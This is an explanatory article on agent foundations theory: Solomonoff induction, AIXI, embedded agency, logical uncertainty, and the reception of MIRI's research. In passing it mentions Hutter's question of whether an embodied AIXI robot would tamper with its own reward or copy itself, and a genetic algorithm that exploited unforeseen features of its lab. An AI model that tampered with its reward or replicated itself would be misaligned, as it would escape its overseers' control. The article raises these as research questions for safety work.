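# Realistic World Models and Logical Uncertainty in the Theory of General-Purpose AI Agents

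## Background: ideal agents that stand outside their world

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Its world model is what it uses to predict its observations and the results of its actions. A chess program has a built-in world model, since the rules of chess determine the result of every move. A general-purpose agent has to learn most of its model from experience, and a branch of mathematics describes how an ideal learner would do this. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, laid the groundwork with a theory of prediction in 1964, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it in 2000 to agents that act. Their ideal learner has unlimited computing power and is outside the world it learns about.

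Any real agent is a physical part of its world, far smaller than that world and subject to its laws. In 2014 and 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argued that the classical theory does not describe such agents. They called for an account of realistic world models, meaning models that could be true of the agent's actual world, which contains and computes the agent. They also raised the problem of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, and held that any reliable general-purpose agent must face both problems. This section describes the classical theory they were criticizing.

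### What a learning problem has to specify

The claim that an algorithm is a good learner has no definite meaning until someone specifies what it has to learn. In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) divide this into three questions: which worlds are possible, how to score the agent in a given world, and how much weight each world carries in the total.

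A careless answer to any of these questions makes the problem worthless. Soares (2015) points out in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that if all the weight is on a single world, the best-scoring program is whichever one has that world hard-coded, and it has learned nothing. If every conceivable pattern is a possible world and all have equal weight, no learner beats blind guessing on average. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that every method needs assumptions that help in some circumstances and hurt in others. A score that records only whether a guess was right treats a forecaster who said 51 per cent the same as one who said 99 per cent.

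### Solomonoff's induction problem

Solomonoff's problem divides the universe into an environment and an agent, which interact only through the environment's bits and the agent's predictions. Each turn, the environment emits one bit, a 0 or a 1. The agent sees the bits so far and gives a probability that the next one is 1.

The possible worlds are all Turing machines whose output tape only moves forward. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer program, so the hypothesis class (the set of possible worlds to which the agent gives some probability) includes every bit sequence that a program could print, such as the binary digits of pi, a digitized film, or the readings of a simulated weather station. The class also covers random environments. No program prints a typical run of coin flips, but Hutter (2012) notes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that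 a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

For the score, Soares uses the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what in fact happened. On a single machine M, the agent A scores

$$S_M(A)=\sum_{t}\big[M_t\log A_t+(1-M_t)\log(1-A_t)\big]$$

where M_t is the bit that M prints on turn t, A_t is the probability that A had given to a 1 on that turn, and the sum runs for as long as M goes on printing. Only one of the two terms matters on any turn, because the other has a zero in front of it. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that was certain and right scores 0 for the turn, one that said "half and half" scores −1, and one that was certain and wrong scores minus infinity. Zero is therefore the best possible total. On an endless output the sum may run off without limit, but Soares remarks that it still serves to compare agents.

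That leaves the weights. Fix a universal Turing machine U, which is a machine that can run any other machine's program, and write ⟨M⟩ for the number of bits it takes to specify M to U. Each machine gets the weight 2 to the power of minus ⟨M⟩, so that every extra bit of program halves it. The agent's total is

$$SI(A)=\sum_{M}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,S_M(A)$$

These weights make up the Solomonoff prior, a probability distribution over all computable environments that gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Soares's argument for it begins with the fact that there are 2^N different programs of N bits. As N grows, any particular one must therefore get less weight if the weights are to add up to 1.

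The ideal solution to this problem, like the theory itself, is called Solomonoff induction. The agent starts with every machine at its prior weight. After each observation, it discards every machine that would have printed a different bit or stopped printing by then. The probability it assigns to the next bit being a 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to machines about to print a 1.

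A toy example has three programs. "Print all 1s" is 3 bits long, "print 10 over and over" is 5, and "print 11, then all 0s" is 7. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/128, a ratio of 16:4:1.

| Program | Length | Share at the start | Share after 1 | Share after 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 1s | 3 bits | 16/21 | 16/21 | 16/17 |
| 10 repeated | 5 bits | 4/21 | 4/21 | 0 |
| 11, then all 0s | 7 bits | 1/21 | 1/21 | 1/17 |

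All three programs begin with a 1, so a first 1 rules none of them out. Two of them continue with another 1, and together they hold 17 of the 21 parts, so the agent gives the next 1 a probability of 17/21, or about 81 per cent. If that 1 arrives, "10 repeated" is ruled out. Of the two programs left, only "all 1s" predicts a third 1, so the agent gives it a probability of 16/17, or about 94 per cent. If the third digit is a 0 instead, only "11, then all 0s" remains, and the agent predicts 0 with certainty from then on.

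In the all-1s world, the agent gave the successive bits probabilities of 1, 17/21, 16/17, and then 1 forever. Its total score is the logarithm of their product, 16/21, which is about −0.39. In the world of "11, then all 0s", the product is 1/21 and the score is about −4.39. In both worlds, the total score is the logarithm of the true program's starting share. The theory's guarantees about prediction depend on this fact.

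In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defend the preference for short programs as common sense, citing Occam's razor. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but an intelligence test would mark that answer wrong. Not everyone accepts the step from this intuition to a mathematical definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses Legg and Hutter's wide range of environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

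Sterkenburg's objection goes deeper, because he asks what the razor contributes to the result. He argues that the predictor converges on the truth because every hypothesis in the class has some positive weight, which doesn't require any reference to short programs. The toy case supports him. If the weights are reversed to 1:4:16, an agent in the all-1s world will bet heavily on a 0 after seeing 11. It will lose 4.39 bits instead of 0.39, and then predict perfectly forever. The preference for simplicity determines how much the agent loses before it converges in a given world. Whether that preference reduces the loss overall depends on whether the actual world is one of the simple ones, which is an assumption the mathematics does not prove.

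Which programs count as short also depends on the choice of U. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translating program, so switching machines changes the length of a description by at most a constant. Legg and Hutter say this constant is small for reasonable machines. But Sterkenburg points out that, for any given sequence, the ratio between the probabilities assigned by two priors based on different machines can take any value, depending on the machines chosen.

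No program can carry out Solomonoff induction. The argument goes back to Hilary Putnam's 1963 criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. Suppose that some program did eventually predict every computable sequence correctly. One could then construct a sequence to defeat it by running the predictor at each step and printing a bit to which it gives a probability of one half or less. This procedure is a program, so the sequence is computable, yet the predictor never settles on the right answers. A predictor able to learn every computable world therefore cannot be computable. Solomonoff's ideal predictor gives some weight to every computable world, but it could not exist inside any of them. Computable approximations to its predictions converge in the limit, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one, and there is no way to tell when it is safe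 to stop.

### Adding actions: Hutter's interaction problem and AIXI

An agent must act as well as predict. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) combined Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. In each cycle, the agent sends an action to the environment, which returns an observation and a reward, a number that the agent tries to accumulate.

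Legg and Hutter illustrate the arrangement with a game played with two 50-cent coins. Each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up and wins both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds, while guessing none or two wins a quarter of them. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that learns will notice after a while and change its guess.

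AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent for the general case, where the game itself is unknown. It plans for the highest expected reward under a Solomonoff-style prior, and Hutter writes its choice of action in cycle k, for a lifetime of m cycles, in one line:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. For one complete history of actions, observations and rewards, from the first cycle to the last, the final sum adds up the weights of all programs q that would respond to those actions with exactly those observations and rewards. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Programs that contradict what has already happened contribute nothing, which is how AIXI learns. The square bracket is the total reward still to come in that history. The alternating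 sums and maxima work backwards from the end of the agent's life, averaging over what the environment might do and picking the best action at each of the agent's turns.

The alternation matters because a fixed sequence of actions cannot react to anything the agent observes. Soares's simpler description of AIXI leaves this out, presenting an agent that ranks whole sequences of actions and starts on the best one. For example, an environment might show a coin in one cycle and give a reward in the next for naming the side that came up. Every fixed sequence of actions wins half the time, while the plan "name whatever I see" always wins. Hutter's formula finds plans of this kind.

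AIXI has flaws even on its own terms. Soares describes one that he considers a minor quibble. A button takes away 1 point when pressed, gives 10 points h steps later, and takes away 100 points on the step after that. An AIXI that always looks exactly h steps ahead sees the 10-point gain but never the 100-point loss, so it keeps pressing the button forever, no matter how well it knows the rule.

To say how good an agent is, as opposed to how the best one would act, Legg and Hutter put a number on their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg-Hutter measure of an agent π is

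$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here E is the set of computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, and V is π's expected total reward in the environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion 0s has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long irregular string needs a program about as long as itself.

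Legg and Hutter cap total reward instead of discounting later rewards at a fixed rate, as is usual. With a discount factor of 0.95 per cycle, an agent hardly looks more than 20 cycles ahead, and for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. They wanted a single definition of intelligence, without a parameter for how patient the agent is. Soares writes the measure as LH(A), the sum over machines M of 2 to the minus ⟨M⟩ times the reward that A collects from M. This form makes it clear that the measure derives from SI(A). The worlds are still Turing machines and short programs still get more weight, but the machines now take input and the score is reward instead of predictive accuracy.

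The measure ranks some familiar cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, collects a great deal of reward in one rather complex environment and little elsewhere, so it ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations. The measure also favours good judgement over good luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who offers a player twenty ten-dollar notes, one at a time, and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets the note for a "Yes" and nothing for a "No", but the questioner shoots a player who answers "Yes" in the thirteenth round. A player who has noticed that "Yes" earns money will probably be shot, while one who hasn't noticed might survive. The measure still ranks the first player higher because it averages over all environments.

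AIXI has the highest possible value of Υ by construction, but both AIXI and the measure are uncomputable. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore looked for an approximation of the measure that could be made into a practical test. Hutter reports on MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that approximates AIXI. It predicts with a method from data compression and plans with a search algorithm that had succeeded in computer Go. It learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Soares grants that if agents in the world really faced Hutter's interaction problem, general intelligence would come down to approximating AIXI.

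### Dualistic and embedded agents

His reason for thinking otherwise is the separation between agent and world that Solomonoff started with. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains this separation through two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he is smart enough to hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change.

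Alexei is a dualistic agent, one that the theory models as separate from its environment and connected to it only by inputs and outputs. AIXI is another. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls it a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's division of mind from matter. AIXI adapts its actions to what it observes, but in its model nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the policy that chooses them. Dualism is harmless in a board game, because moves on the board can't alter the player's brain.

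Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of her environment, made of its materials and subject to its laws. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of such an agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of parts similar to those that make up everything else. They warn against treating these as four separate difficulties. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear which outputs are the agent's own.

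When Hutter describes AIXI as an agent "embedded" in an unknown environment, he means only that the two exchange signals. In the 2012 article, he does consider the new questions that a body would raise. He imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain released into society, with its reward tied partly to its battery level and the condition of its limbs, and asks whether it would tamper with its own reward, copy itself, or kill itself. He answers tentatively and admits that much of this area is unexplored.

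### Logical omniscience and logical uncertainty

Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game would do in response to a given series of button presses. Standard probability theory similarly assumes that every reasoner knows all the logical consequences of what it believes, an assumption called logical omniscience. Under this assumption, a reasoner must be fully confident in every logical truth and can never consider a claim more probable than one that follows from it, however long the proof.

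Soares and Fallenstein use a black box to show what the assumption hides. Inside the box is a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated contraption that takes a ball from one input chute and sends it out through one of two output chutes. One reasoner does not know which machine the box contains, and so cannot say where the ball will come out. Probability theory handles this case well. The reasoner assigns a probability to each possible machine, and the probability of each output chute is the total for the machines that lead to it. Another reasoner has the complete plans but still cannot say where the ball will come out, because the machine is too complicated to follow through in the time she has. Probability theory does not help her, because it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows the chute.

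Her condition is logical uncertainty. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes a logically uncertain reasoner as one who knows the programming language and the program but not what the program outputs. *Logical Induction*, a later paper from the same line of research, distinguishes this from ordinary ignorance by comparing a coin that has landed out of sight with a known program that will search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture in mathematics, for a large but finite time. Somebody has to look at the coin to learn how it fell. The facts the reasoner already has determine whether the search will succeed, and she can revise her opinion about it by thought alone, "in a dark room".

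Solomonoff induction does not represent that second sort of doubt. In the toy case, it was easy to see what each of the three programs would print next. But a fourth program might print 1s while searching for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and switch to 0s if it finds one. After a thousand 1s, this program still fits the data and keeps its share of the weight. To include its prediction for the next bit, the agent has to know whether the search will have found a proof by then, and the theory assumes that the agent knows.

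## Why world-modelling and logical uncertainty are treated as general problems

Solomonoff induction puts the agent outside the world and assumes the agent knows what every program will do. MIRI came to treat these assumptions as a pair, though one could try to correct them separately. Its undated research overview, *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, describes realistic world-modelling and logical uncertainty together as "general problems for highly reliable agent design". MIRI wanted world models in which programmers could locate both the agent's physical state and the outcomes they want.

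The grouping comes from the 2014 research agenda, in which Soares and Fallenstein set three challenges: to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, to give it good goals, and to make sure that it lets its programmers correct their mistakes. World-modelling and logical uncertainty both belong to the first challenge, along with decision theory (here, the study of how to identify the best available action) and "Vingean reflection" (the study of how an agent can reason about agents smarter than itself). By January 2015, Soares, Fallenstein and their colleagues had written six supporting papers, one for each of the agenda's topics.

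### What makes a problem general

An agent that runs a power grid and one that searches for new drugs are both machines inside the world they make predictions about, and both will have information whose consequences they lack the time to derive. They share these problems even though their goals differ, whereas a badly stated goal for the grid would not affect the drug search. Soares and Fallenstein say that an agent reasons under logical uncertainty whenever it thinks through where a plan would lead, what a program would do if it ran, or what an observation implies. On their view, this covers almost all the reasoning that a smarter-than-human agent would do.

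Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, argues that any artificial general intelligence, even one that doesn't reason by proving theorems, will meet problems whose answers it can't deduce and will have to manage the resulting uncertainty somehow. He says that advanced AI systems will almost certainly not be logic-based, and that the systems he has in mind need not resemble theorem-provers any more than people do. MIRI still works with logic because mathematicians already have good tools for stating claims like "this program outputs 7".

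Calling world-modelling and logical uncertainty "general" problems involves two claims. The first, which is hard to deny, is that every agent acts in a world it cannot compute. This includes a trained neural network that never represents a hypothesis explicitly. The second is that designers need a theory of this situation before they can build reliable agents, and most of the dispute has been over this claim.

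Generality also made the problems harder to justify as safety research. Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that allowed immediate progress, that few others were studying, that people could not safely leave to an AI, and that bore more on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) than on intelligence in general. A problem that every agent faces does not obviously meet the last criterion. They concede that logical uncertainty sounds to some people like generic AI theory, and that progress on it might make intelligent systems easier to build. But they argue that progress would make it "markedly easier to design aligned systems in particular", because designers could judge their practical methods against a known standard instead of relying on intuition.

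### From a place in the world to logical uncertainty

The argument that joins the two problems has four steps:

1. The agent is a physical process inside its world.
2. The world carries out all of the agent's computations along with everything else that happens, so it computes more than the agent can.
3. If the agent's hypotheses are to include its actual world, the agent must reason about a world it cannot run.
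4. An agent that has a world's program but cannot work out what the program does is logically uncertain.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that reasoning about an environment from within is "inherently a problem of reasoning under logical uncertainty".

Soares illustrates the difficulty with a simplified version of Solomonoff induction. The original considers infinitely many programs, some of which never stop. Limiting it to programs below a certain length, and stopping each after a fixed number of steps per turn, makes it computable. AIXItl, a computable version of Hutter's AIXI, has similar limits.

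Suppose programs are limited to 20 bits and 1,000 steps per turn. There are 2,097,150 bit strings of length 1 to 20, each a possible program. The inductor runs all of them to predict its next observation, so a turn can take it about 2.1 billion steps. Any world that contains this inductor must carry out at least that many steps between observations. But the inductor's hypotheses include only worlds that complete a turn within 1,000 steps. They therefore exclude every world in which it could exist, so the inductor, as Soares puts it, "would assign zero probability to its own existence".

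More computing power doesn't help, because the cost of the inductor goes up with its limits. With programs of up to l bits and t steps each, it needs up to

$$(2^{\,l+1}-2)\times t$$

steps per turn, which is always more than t.

| Longest program | Number of programs | Steps allowed to a world per turn | Steps the inductor may need per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 2,046 | 1,000 | about 2 million |
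| 20 bits | 2,097,150 | 1,000 | about 2.1 billion |
| 20 bits | 2,097,150 | 1,000,000 | about 2.1 trillion |
| 30 bits | 2,147,483,646 | 1,000 | about 2.1 trillion |

The figures in the last column are upper bounds, since many short programs will stop early. The conclusion would hold with much lower figures, because a single program that loops forever uses all t steps it is allowed, and the inductor still has to run all the others. It also holds for a real universe, where many things happen at once. The inductor's hypotheses are Turing machines, which do one thing at a time, so a machine that simulates such a universe must take separate steps for everything in it, including each step of the inductor.

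Evidence can't correct the omission either. Observations only shift weight among programs that already have some, so a world that starts with zero weight stays at zero. The inductor may still predict well for a time if some small program happens to imitate its surroundings, but it can never identify the world it is in.

This example fits the way MIRI looked for problems. Soares says its researchers imagined designing a safe AI with a computer the size of Jupiter and focused on the obstacles they didn't know how to overcome even in principle. A computer that large would still be part of the universe, so the problem in this example would remain.

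### The agent's own source code

A tempting version of the argument says that a complete description of the world, including the agent, could not fit inside the agent. That version is wrong, because a thing can contain a full description of itself. An English instruction can do it:

> Print two copies of the following, the second in quotation marks: "Print two copies of the following, the second in quotation marks:"

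Anyone who carries out this instruction will write down the instruction itself. A program can likewise print its own source code. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result, the recursion theorem, in 1938. For any task that takes a program's source code as input, there is a program that performs the task on its own source code.

Even a very large world can have a short description. The Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, takes only a few lines of code but can fill an endless grid with activity. An agent could easily store a somewhat longer program that runs every possible program, doing a little of each in turn, and whose history therefore contains every computable world.

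The agent cannot work out everything that such a description implies. If a program tries to predict its own output by running a copy of itself, the copy begins by running another copy, which begins by running another, and no copy ever prints anything. An agent that has to answer within 1,000 steps cannot simulate all 1,000 of them and still have steps left to use the result. And if a program is written to predict what it will print and then print something else, its prediction cannot be correct.

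This objection corrects the argument for pairing the two problems and also strengthens it. If storage were the obstacle, the agent would only lack some information about the world, which ordinary probability theory can handle. But an agent that has the whole description and can't derive its consequences is logically uncertain, like the woman with the plans of the Rube Goldberg machine.

### How much follows from not being able to run the world

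An agent that can't simulate a world may still know a great deal about it. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead from a few equations, without simulating ocean currents. Being unable to simulate the world leaves the agent with some logical uncertainty, but the argument doesn't establish how much.

A real agent has logical uncertainty for two separate reasons. It is part of the world it models, and it is small compared with that world. In a world that contains only an agent and a lamp that blinks once a second, the agent can predict the lamp perfectly, but it can't simulate the whole world because it would have to simulate itself. All its logical uncertainty is about itself and anything that depends on what it does. In a world as big as the real one, an agent is also unsure about things that have nothing to do with it. For example, it may know the relevant chemistry but lack the computing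 time to work out how a protein will fold.

The third step of the argument also applies only under a condition, namely if the agent considers its actual world. An agent could avoid the difficulty by considering only simplified models. Engineers routinely use such models, as when a bridge designer treats steel as a continuous material and ignores its atoms. The agent could run all of its simplified models, but none of them would be true, and the guarantees for Solomonoff induction apply only when the true world is among the hypotheses. The argument therefore shows that an agent must either reason about a world it can't run or do without a true hypothesis.

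Another shortcut is to treat the result of any computation that is too hard as random. Someone who doesn't know the ten-thousandth digit of pi loses little by giving each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10 per cent. But she may later compute the digit and become certain of it without observing anything new about the world. Standard probability theory has rules for updating probabilities after an observation but not after a calculation. The shortcut therefore works only until the agent thinks longer, when it needs rules for how its probabilities should change as a result.

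### Why neither problem reduces to the other

A chess program has logical uncertainty even though it is not part of the game it reasons about. The rules determine whether White can force a win from any given position, and the program has all the rules, but in most positions it is still uncertain of the answer. A full theory of how an agent fits into its world would not improve its play.

Conversely, an agent with a device that instantly answers any question about what a program will do would have no logical uncertainty, but its designers would still have to decide which worlds it should consider. (Programs that consult the device themselves need special care, which is what reflective oracles are for.) Soares points out that almost no Turing machines contain the agent, so it would be odd to test the agent on all of them. Picking out those that do contain it requires defining what it means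 for a Turing machine to "embed" an algorithm, and he reports that intuitions about this have been hard to formalize.

The designers would also need a way to score the agent. Solomonoff's agent is scored only on its predictions of the next bit, but an agent in the world might also build a better sensor or rearrange its surroundings to make them more predictable. Soares asks whether either of these should raise its score. The device could not settle this, because the question is not about what some program does. It also could not find the things a goal refers to, such as diamonds or people, inside a program's memory until someone had defined what to look for.

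Soares comes close to reducing physical uncertainty to logical uncertainty. He divides physical uncertainty into logical uncertainty about what the laws of physics entail and "indexical" uncertainty about where in the universe one is. A person who knew all the laws and the initial state of the universe might still not know whether it will rain tomorrow, partly because the calculation is too long and partly because she can't tell which of many similar planets she is on. He therefore expects good tools for logical uncertainty to provide most of what is needed to handle uncertainty about facts. He even describes the whole AI problem as a problem of logical uncertainty. In this description, a function takes the agent's next action as input and outputs how good the universe will be if the agent takes it, and the task is to find an input with a high output.

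But both proposals leave much of world-modelling undone. To find out where it is in the universe, an agent has to connect its model of the world with its own observations, and a theory of embedded agents lacks exactly this connection. Writing down the function requires a model of the universe, a way to say what would happen if the agent acted differently, and a statement of the goal in the model's terms. Soares acknowledges part of this when he assigns the choice of the right function to decision theory. The division of physical uncertainty also assumes that the physical laws are known. A scientist who doesn't know them has a further kind of uncertainty, unless she believes that every possible set of laws has its own real universe and wonders only which one she lives in.

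World-modelling depends on logical uncertainty more than the reverse. Soares and Fallenstein think a theory of logical uncertainty is needed even to state the problem of naturalized induction, which is learning about a world that contains and computes the learner. They do not claim the converse. MIRI expected decision theory and game theory to need the same extension.

One of the reviewers whom Soares answered in 2016 thought that reasoning about hypothetical actions might help with logical uncertainty, but that work on logical uncertainty would not help with this part of decision theory. Soares replied with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better by cooperating. Suppose two copies of one deterministic program play it. Each should see that the other will make the same choice it does. But the program will either cooperate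 or betray, and the option it doesn't choose is logically impossible. To compare the two options, each copy has to reason about what would follow from a logical impossibility.

### Whether the theory has to come first

Soares and Fallenstein argue that designers should have a theory of logical uncertainty before they build very capable agents. This needs a further argument, because people have never been able to compute the world they live in, yet they built bridges and aircraft without such a theory. Soares and Fallenstein hold that confidence in a system requires understanding exactly what problem it is supposed to solve and why this particular system should solve it. Nobody can explain why a system works before it exists, but researchers can work on stating the problem in advance.

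This approach follows Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess. Shannon described an ideal player that considers every legal move and every reply until each line of play has ended. It marks the final positions as wins, draws or losses and works backwards, with each side choosing its best option at its turn. No computer could complete this search for chess. But the procedure defines what a good move is, so a programmer who uses a shortcut, such as looking five moves ahead and counting the pieces, can say what the shortcut approximates and where it is likely to fail.

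Soares and Fallenstein stress that this was not obvious beforehand. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a touring exhibit that supposedly played chess by clockwork. Poe compared it with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He reasoned that gears can do algebra because each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent's reply is even less determined, so he concluded that no mere machine could play the game. He lacked the idea of a search tree, which lets a machine examine all possible moves without knowing which one will come next. Soares and Fallenstein believe that general intelligence still lacks the kind of theoretical account that Claude Shannon gave for chess.

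The comparison with chess shows that even an ideal solution that nobody can carry out can make practical shortcuts easier to understand. It is weaker evidence that the ideal has to come first. Shannon could start from a precise problem because chess already had complete rules and an exact definition of checkmate, but general intelligence still lacks a precise problem statement. Soares and Fallenstein also grant that application has often preceded theory, and they limit their claim to safety-critical work, where mistakes can kill people.

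Soares and Fallenstein show how such mistakes arise by citing an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. The experiment used a genetic algorithm, which varies designs and keeps the more successful ones, to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein observe that the algorithm would not have found this solution in a simulation limited to the features that seemed relevant. They infer that good behaviour in tests is not enough for systems that act in the real world, especially those whose strategies go beyond what their designers can imagine.

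The example supports a warning about designers' models more than it supports the need for a theory. The designers were wrong about which features of the laboratory mattered, while the genetic algorithm had no world model at all. They couldn't have learned from a general theory of world models that there were computers nearby, and a test in another building would probably have exposed the radio. Soares and Fallenstein could answer that the designers of a much smarter system won't know which test to run. That is a good reason to distrust testing, but it doesn't show that a theory would do better.

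They also consider whether people could leave machines to develop the theory. They argue that people who had the mathematics of ideal probabilistic reasoning could ask a capable system to find better approximations to it. Without probability theory, they could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and it would be hard to tell whether the system had done what they wanted. This argument applies to logical uncertainty, which had no comparable standard in 2014. MIRI's logical induction has since supplied a candidate, though it is far too slow to run in practice.

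Soares and Fallenstein predicted that designers using poorly understood methods might build even a superintelligent system without understanding why it worked, but they thought it unlikely that anyone could then align it. Capable systems built without the theory therefore don't refute the argument. A counterexample would have to be a very capable system that is also reliable, and that people have good grounds to rely on, even though its designers never had a theory of how an agent should reason about a world it can't compute.

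### The Open Philanthropy review

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making initiative run by staff of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, carried out the most thorough outside assessment of this research. MIRI submitted five recent results that it considered noteworthy. Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student, assessed the written papers between them. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety.

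Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund, though it called the second judgement "particularly tentative". The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. In its summary of the advisers' discussion, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. There was strong agreement that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

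Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, the fifth concerned reasoning about computations similar to one's own, and none concerned realistic world models. The verdict on the agenda's relevance applies to both world-modelling and logical uncertainty, but the verdict on progress is based on work on only the second of the two.

One adviser expected agents to reason by heuristics, using logic only when it was useful, and doubted that foundational problems of logic would affect them. Soares answered that if a heuristic approximates something that doesn't work, the heuristic probably won't work very well either. This reply is fair when a heuristic approximates an ideal, but it is weaker against methods that people have found to work without any ideal in mind.

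Another adviser questioned the guarantees in MIRI's theorems, which described what a reasoner would believe eventually, given unlimited time. The adviser wrote that a system satisfying such a guarantee could still be certain of a falsehood at any moment when someone used it, while a system that missed some pattern could be quite safe if its confidence was reasonable. The adviser suggested a better model for safety research in double Q-learning, which corrects a popular training algorithm's systematic overestimates of how good its situation is. Soares agreed that this was valuable work, but he expected the machine-learning community to do it without MIRI. He described MIRI's aim as filling "the most basic gaps in our understanding of good reasoning".

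Neither Soares nor the advisers expected the people who built the first smarter-than-human systems to have, by default, a principled understanding of how those systems reasoned. In his view, they disagreed about how hard it would be to align such systems without that understanding, and he was far more pessimistic than the advisers. He also thought that basic research could more easily change which kind of AI came first, perhaps by a shift as large as the one from expert systems, with their hand-written rules, to deep learning. No such shift has happened, and the most capable systems are still based on deep learning. The success of deep learning does not settle whether he was right to be pessimistic about alignment without theory.

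MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable on the whole. It added that two of the papers the reviewers disliked had led directly to logical induction, which was still unpublished and which they had not seen. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, their reaction was weak evidence against the work, but it would also mean that MIRI was asking donors to trust a programme whose value outside experts could not easily check.

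Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. It still gave $500,000, partly because it was uncertain about its own verdict and few others were working on the risks of advanced AI. A year later, it granted $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) cites a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher as a main reason. On balance, its advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable.

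### MIRI's change of strategy

By then, MIRI had begun to turn to other work. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that Agent Foundations, the research programme behind the 2014 agenda, was a main focus from 2013. From 2017 to 2020, MIRI gave priority to a new, engineering-heavy line of alignment research, which Soares wrote in December 2020 had "largely failed". He was not referring to the work on world models and logical uncertainty, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale.

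In 2023, MIRI began prioritizing policy and public communication over research. Bourgon explains that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and that the field had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of his colleagues expected, and the public and policymakers had proved more receptive to warnings about extinction. MIRI now put more hope in an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. One colleague disagreed in a note to the update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run and that its experience with Agent Foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for regulation.

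In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI still promised support for various technical research programmes. But in August, Abram Demski (2024) announced in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the Agent Foundations team as part of the change. Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, had been out of a job for a little over a month by then. In a reply to Roko (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of MIRI's communications staff said that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before".

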